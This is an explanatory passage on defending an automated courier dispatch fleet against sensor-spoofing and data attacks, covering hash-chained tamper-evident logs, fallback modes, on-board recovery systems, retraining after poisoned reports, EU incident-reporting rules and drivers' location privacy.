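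Recording this much takes little computing time or storage. The full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If each of the 30 courier vans reports its position every 10 seconds, they send 108,000 reports in a ten-hour day, which would add about 5 seconds of computing and 55 megabytes of data.

### Chaining the records together

A hash chain makes later changes to the log detectable. Each record gets a hash computed from its own contents and the previous record's hash:

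hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ),

where H is a hash function and h₀ is a fixed public value. In the table, an intruder has altered the second of three records. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| | Original record | Stored hash | Record after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Van 21 reports a position near the pharmacy | 7a3f | Unchanged | 7a3f |
| 2 | Dispatcher sends van 21 | c09e | Dispatcher sends van 7 | 51b8 |
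| 3 | Van 21 collects the parcel | e4d2 | Unchanged | 9f06 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that the second hash no longer matches. If the intruder replaces c09e with 51b8, the third hash fails instead, because it depends on the second. But an intruder who controls the whole log can replace the third hash as well. Computing H requires no secret, so the intruder can quickly rebuild even a long chain and make it consistent from beginning to end.

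A copy of the latest hash, stored elsewhere, reveals that the chain was rebuilt because the copy still reads e4d2. The company should store the number of records with it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological design software, points out that the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so someone could delete the third record and leave a shorter log that still looks valid.

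*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, signs the latest hash at intervals or deposits it with a separate service. The interval determines how much recent history an intruder could remove without immediate detection. If the courier company deposits a hash every ten minutes, an intruder could remove about 20 assignments.

The copy is useful only if whoever administers the log cannot change it. *QCIVET* (2026) lists public logs, timestamp authorities and blockchains as options for holding it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a public blockchain when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party, and put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events. A courier company and its insurer can instead agree on a timestamp service in advance.

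A signature on each hash stops outsiders from forging entries, but an intruder on the log server may be able to use the signing key. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a remedy that *VCT* (2026) describes as a hash chain with evolving keys. The logger replaces its key after every record and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at 10:42 can then forge entries from then on, but does not have the keys that protect earlier ones.

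Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a fast version of this for Linux servers. They point out that storing every tag openly beside its record lets an intruder delete the latest records and replace the current tag with an older one, so their system encrypts the stored tags. Under heavy load, the other logging systems they tested lost between 31% and 98% of their records, while theirs lost almost none. An intruder might exploit such losses by flooding a server with harmless events.

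The courier company should also have different people administer the dispatcher and the log. Whoever runs the dispatcher may add records to the log but not delete them, and whoever administers the log cannot issue orders.

### What an intact log can miss

A perfect chain of log records can still preserve false data, as the ground logs did in Vanlyssel and colleagues' satellite experiment. They cite a real precedent in Stuxnet, malware that falsified sensor values at Iran's Natanz plant so that operators saw normal readings while it damaged hundreds of centrifuges. The log therefore has to include independent evidence, such as a parcel scan, beside each reported position.

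The log may also be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee the integrity of recorded events, but not that every event reaches the recorder or that anything written after an intruder takes over the machine is true. Drivers' phones can keep their own list of orders received as a check on the log. If the phones received 1,203 orders in a day and the log holds 1,200, three orders bypassed the log.

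None of this detects an attack unless someone or something reads the log. A small program on a separate machine could recompute the chain every hour, check it against the outside copy, and compare predicted pickup times with actual ones. One pickup 14 minutes late may be due to traffic, but three in a row for the same van justify a phone call. The program should also raise an alarm when records stop arriving.

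### Five fallback modes

A fleet that loses one source of information can usually keep working with the others. The table gives five modes for the courier fleet, from least to most disruptive, with illustrative triggers and limits.

| Mode | Trigger | Time limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one sensor | A van's satellite positions and odometry differ by more than three standard deviations | 20 minutes, or until the next scan | Position wrong by up to 300 metres |
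| Hold the last verified position | A van has no usable sensor | 5 minutes | Pickup estimate wrong by up to 5 minutes |
| Switch to simple rules | The policy keeps breaking its limits, or more than five vans lack a verified position | 2 hours | Jobs take up to 15 minutes, leaving no spare vans |
| Hand over to human dispatchers | The log does not match the outside copy of its hash | 1 hour with one person | 60 requests an hour left waiting |
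| Stop | Someone may be forging orders | 20 minutes | 40 requests left waiting, about two hours to clear |

In the first mode, the van's position is estimated from the rotation of its wheels. With the 2.5% error in wheel radius from the earlier example, the estimate for a van travelling at 10 metres a second is off by 300 metres after 20 minutes, or about half a minute of driving. The second mode suits parked vans best, because a moving van could be five minutes away by the time the limit expires. After that, the dispatcher treats the position as unknown and gives the van no new jobs until its driver scans a parcel or calls.

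The simple rule could give each job to the van that has waited longest in the district. If this rule does no worse than random assignment, the fleet can just keep up with requests, but it will not clear a queue that forms by chance. A human dispatcher who needs a minute per order can handle 60 of the 120 requests an hour, so the company has an hour to call in a second dispatcher. After a stop, the same dispatchers can restart the fleet by phone once they have confirmed each driver's orders.

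A self-driving van needs a similar sequence on board. *REVIVE* (2026), a paper on restoring images from a vandalised camera, recommends that a vehicle not rely on a restored image when confidence in it is low. The vehicle should instead use its other sensors, restrict its driving or stop safely.

### When the attacker wants the fleet to stop

If a cheap jammer can trigger a safety stop, triggering it becomes the easiest way to attack the fleet. A thief may only want a loaded van to stand still in a quiet street, and a rival firm gains from every hour the fleet is idle. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, warn that a drone that lands whenever it detects an attack may let the attacker capture it. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery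 in Autonomous Drones*, report that Iran's government claims to have forced down an American surveillance drone through a cyber-attack.

The courier company can reduce the reward by choosing the stopping places. A driver who gets a stop order continues to the depot or a staffed petrol station, and a self-driving van does the same for as long as it can drive safely. Planners usually have to choose these places in advance, but Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues point out that an otherwise safe area may be unsafe at certain times. For drones, they propose having a language model choose a landing place from camera images and a separate program check the choice, but they have not yet evaluated the design.

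Thresholds for stopping must account for false alarms. Suppose a 20-minute stop delays 40 requests whether or not the attack is real, and failing to stop during a real attack would harm 200. Stopping makes sense only if the probability of an attack exceeds 40/200, or 20%. If attacks occur on one day in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of them but also goes off on 1% of normal days, the probability of an attack after an alarm is 9%. A second alarm from an independent check with the same error rates raises it to 91%. The company should therefore respond to one alarm with a milder mode and stop only after two.

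The company also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems for drones, along with how to tell that an attack has ended and when to call a human. If the dispatcher returned as soon as one check passed, an attacker could make it alternate between modes by switching a jammer on and off. Requiring ten minutes of passed checks and a new parcel scan would prevent rapid switching.

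### Steering a vehicle after its sensors have been deceived

A drone or self-driving van may crash before anyone at the depot reads an alert, so it has to recover on board. DeLorean, a system by Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, does this in four steps.

1. In normal operation, it records the vehicle's position, speed and orientation in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. After an alarm, it discards the current window and keeps the previous one as trustworthy.
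2. It looks for quantities that have changed much more than they do in normal driving, and uses them to identify the sensors under attack.
3. It ignores those sensors and calculates the missing values from the last trustworthy state and a model of the vehicle's motion. It still uses the other sensors.
4. A recovery controller steers the vehicle with the reconstructed values.

The second step, diagnosis, matters because older methods distrusted every sensor after an alarm. When an attack affected one sensor, one such method lengthened simulated missions by 14.5%, compared with 2.4% for DeLorean. Diagnosis also filters out false alarms. In 20 simulated flights with wind and no attack, DeLorean began an unnecessary recovery in one flight, while the alternatives did so in three or four.

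DeLorean recovered vehicles in 93% of cases across four real and two simulated vehicles. A mission succeeded if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination. On the real vehicles, every mission succeeded when the attack affected up to three types of sensor, and 80% succeeded when it affected all five. The researchers added errors to the sensor readings in software instead of physically interfering with the sensors, and there were no obstacles in the vehicles' paths.

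The saved window is a weak point because it has to be longer than an attack can go undetected. The stealthy satellite attacks in these tests went undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. The slow drift in the courier example took about a minute to stand out, so a one-minute window would already contain false positions.

DeLorean scored much lower in a stricter simulated test in *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024). The test included obstacles and forbidden areas, and vehicles had to end within 5 metres of the target. DeLorean succeeded in about 46% of missions, and 81% of its failures ended in a collision. SpecGuard, which trains a recovery policy to respect limits on area, altitude and distance from obstacles, succeeded in 92%, with no collisions. On real vehicles, it succeeded in 18 of 20 drone missions and all 20 rover missions. These results are for attacks on one sensor at a time.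 When the team attacked two sensors at once in simulation, SpecGuard broke at least one limit in 24% of missions.

In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare a drone for unfamiliar attacks. During training, one network receives information about which sensor is under attack and how strong the attack is. A second network learns to match the first network's estimate of the drone's state using only past sensor readings, and the drone flies with this second network. In simulation, the drone completed 88% of missions under attack and 80.7% when the errors grew gradually. When the team trained the system on attacks against one sensor and tested it on attacks against others, the success rate fell to between 50% and 70%.

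In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) tested recovery on a small model car that had to brake at a stop sign. Their software corrects the depth camera's distance estimate only when the camera and the lidar disagree. The car stopped correctly 30 times out of 30 without an attack, 5 times when an attack pattern hid the sign, and 24 times under attack with the correction. (The paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20 stops, not 30.) Most of the remaining failures came when the attack lasted a full three seconds.

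These four systems cannot be ranked by success rate, because the vehicles, attacks and definitions of success differ. None of the systems can repair a dispatcher that has learned from false reports.

### Cleaning the training data and practising a restore

After an attack, the company first uses the log to establish when the attack began. Every policy trained since then is suspect, so the company removes those policies from the list of versions that the dispatcher may restore. The company then returns to the last approved version from before the attack.

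Next, the company can use the log to find the assignments that used a false position, and discard the travel times and outcomes of those jobs. It should keep the requests themselves, because real customers made them, and without them the next policy would be trained on data showing little demand in the affected districts. Deleting only the lying drivers' records would miss the honest vans that the dispatcher sent on longer drives because of the false positions. Deleting all records from the period would be simple but wasteful. If six lying drivers went unnoticed for a week, for example, they affected 1,260 of about 8,400 requests.

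The company then retrains the policy and puts it through the same fixed test days and staged release as any other version. If it cannot determine when the attack began, it has to go back to data it can verify, such as records confirmed by established customers.

A backup is dependable only if someone has restored from it. The fleet clears backlogs so slowly that an 80-minute stoppage at the start of a ten-hour day leaves a queue until closing time, so the company should aim to restore the dispatcher in much less than 80 minutes.

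An exercise shows whether the company can restore its dispatch system. On a quiet morning, staff install the system on a spare server from an offline backup and check its signatures. They compare the log with the hash stored outside the system and run assignments in the background while human dispatchers direct the vans by phone. The company measures how long each step takes and how many records are missing. It should sometimes practise with a backup several months old, because an intruder can remain unnoticed for weeks and recent backups may contain the intruder's software.

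### Duties to monitor and report

UN Regulation No. 155 is in force, and the text in the Official Journal of the European Union includes changes that took effect on 10 January 2025. It covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers with at least one electronic control unit, and some quads with automated driving, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. According to The Art of Service's *UNECE WP.29 R155*, the manufacturer must be able to detect and respond to attacks throughout a vehicle's working life and support forensic analysis, and must report its monitoring results, including new attacks, to the approval authority at least once a year. A courier company that only buys vans has none of these duties, though the manufacturer may need the company's logs.

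The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market, and most of its other requirements follow on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines. If the supplier of the courier company's driver app learns at 9 am on a Monday that intruders are exploiting a flaw in the app, the supplier must send an early warning by 9 am on Tuesday, a full notification by 9 am on Thursday and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

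The act also covers severe incidents, such as an attacker taking over the channel that distributes a product's updates. For these, the final report is due one month after the full notification. The reporting period starts once the manufacturer is reasonably certain that something reportable has happened, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. They must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, so the courier company should hear about a serious flaw in its app. The reporting platform accepts notifications only through a web form, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), so a supplier cannot yet automate the filing.

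Motor vehicles are exempt from the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* points out that diagnostic devices, charging equipment and software added after a vehicle's sale may not be. A remote server counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, so a driver app sold with its dispatch server would probably fall under the act. The act does not cover software that customers use only through a browser, which would exclude a dispatch service that runs entirely in one.

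Fleet operators can have their own reporting duties under other laws. For example, the EU's NIS2 directive requires many larger courier companies to report significant incidents.

### Drivers' location records

A log detailed enough to reconstruct every assignment also shows where each driver took breaks, and may reveal a driver's visit to a clinic. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a driver's location is personal data, and a company may keep it only as long as its purpose requires. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role and retaining only the evidence an investigation needs.

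The courier company could keep the full tracks for 90 days, long enough to investigate an intruder who went unnoticed for a month or two. After that, it could keep only the pickup and delivery positions for each job. This would cut each day's record from 108,000 positions to 2,400. The app should stop reporting a driver's position when their shift ends.

An operator can delete recorded positions without breaking the hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues store each event's encrypted contents separately, and the chain covers only a hash of them. They also give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can read only those three. This protection fails if someone obtains the key used to derive a whole batch of event keys.

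A hash can reveal a location. A city 20 kilometres across contains about 4 million squares measuring 10 metres by 10. Anyone who knows the other details of a record could use a computer to find the location in seconds, by hashing the record with each possible square and seeing which result matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number when it deletes the position.

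Drivers should be able to read their own records and see who else has read them. If the log shows van 21 on the wrong side of the city, its driver may be the first to know that the position is false.
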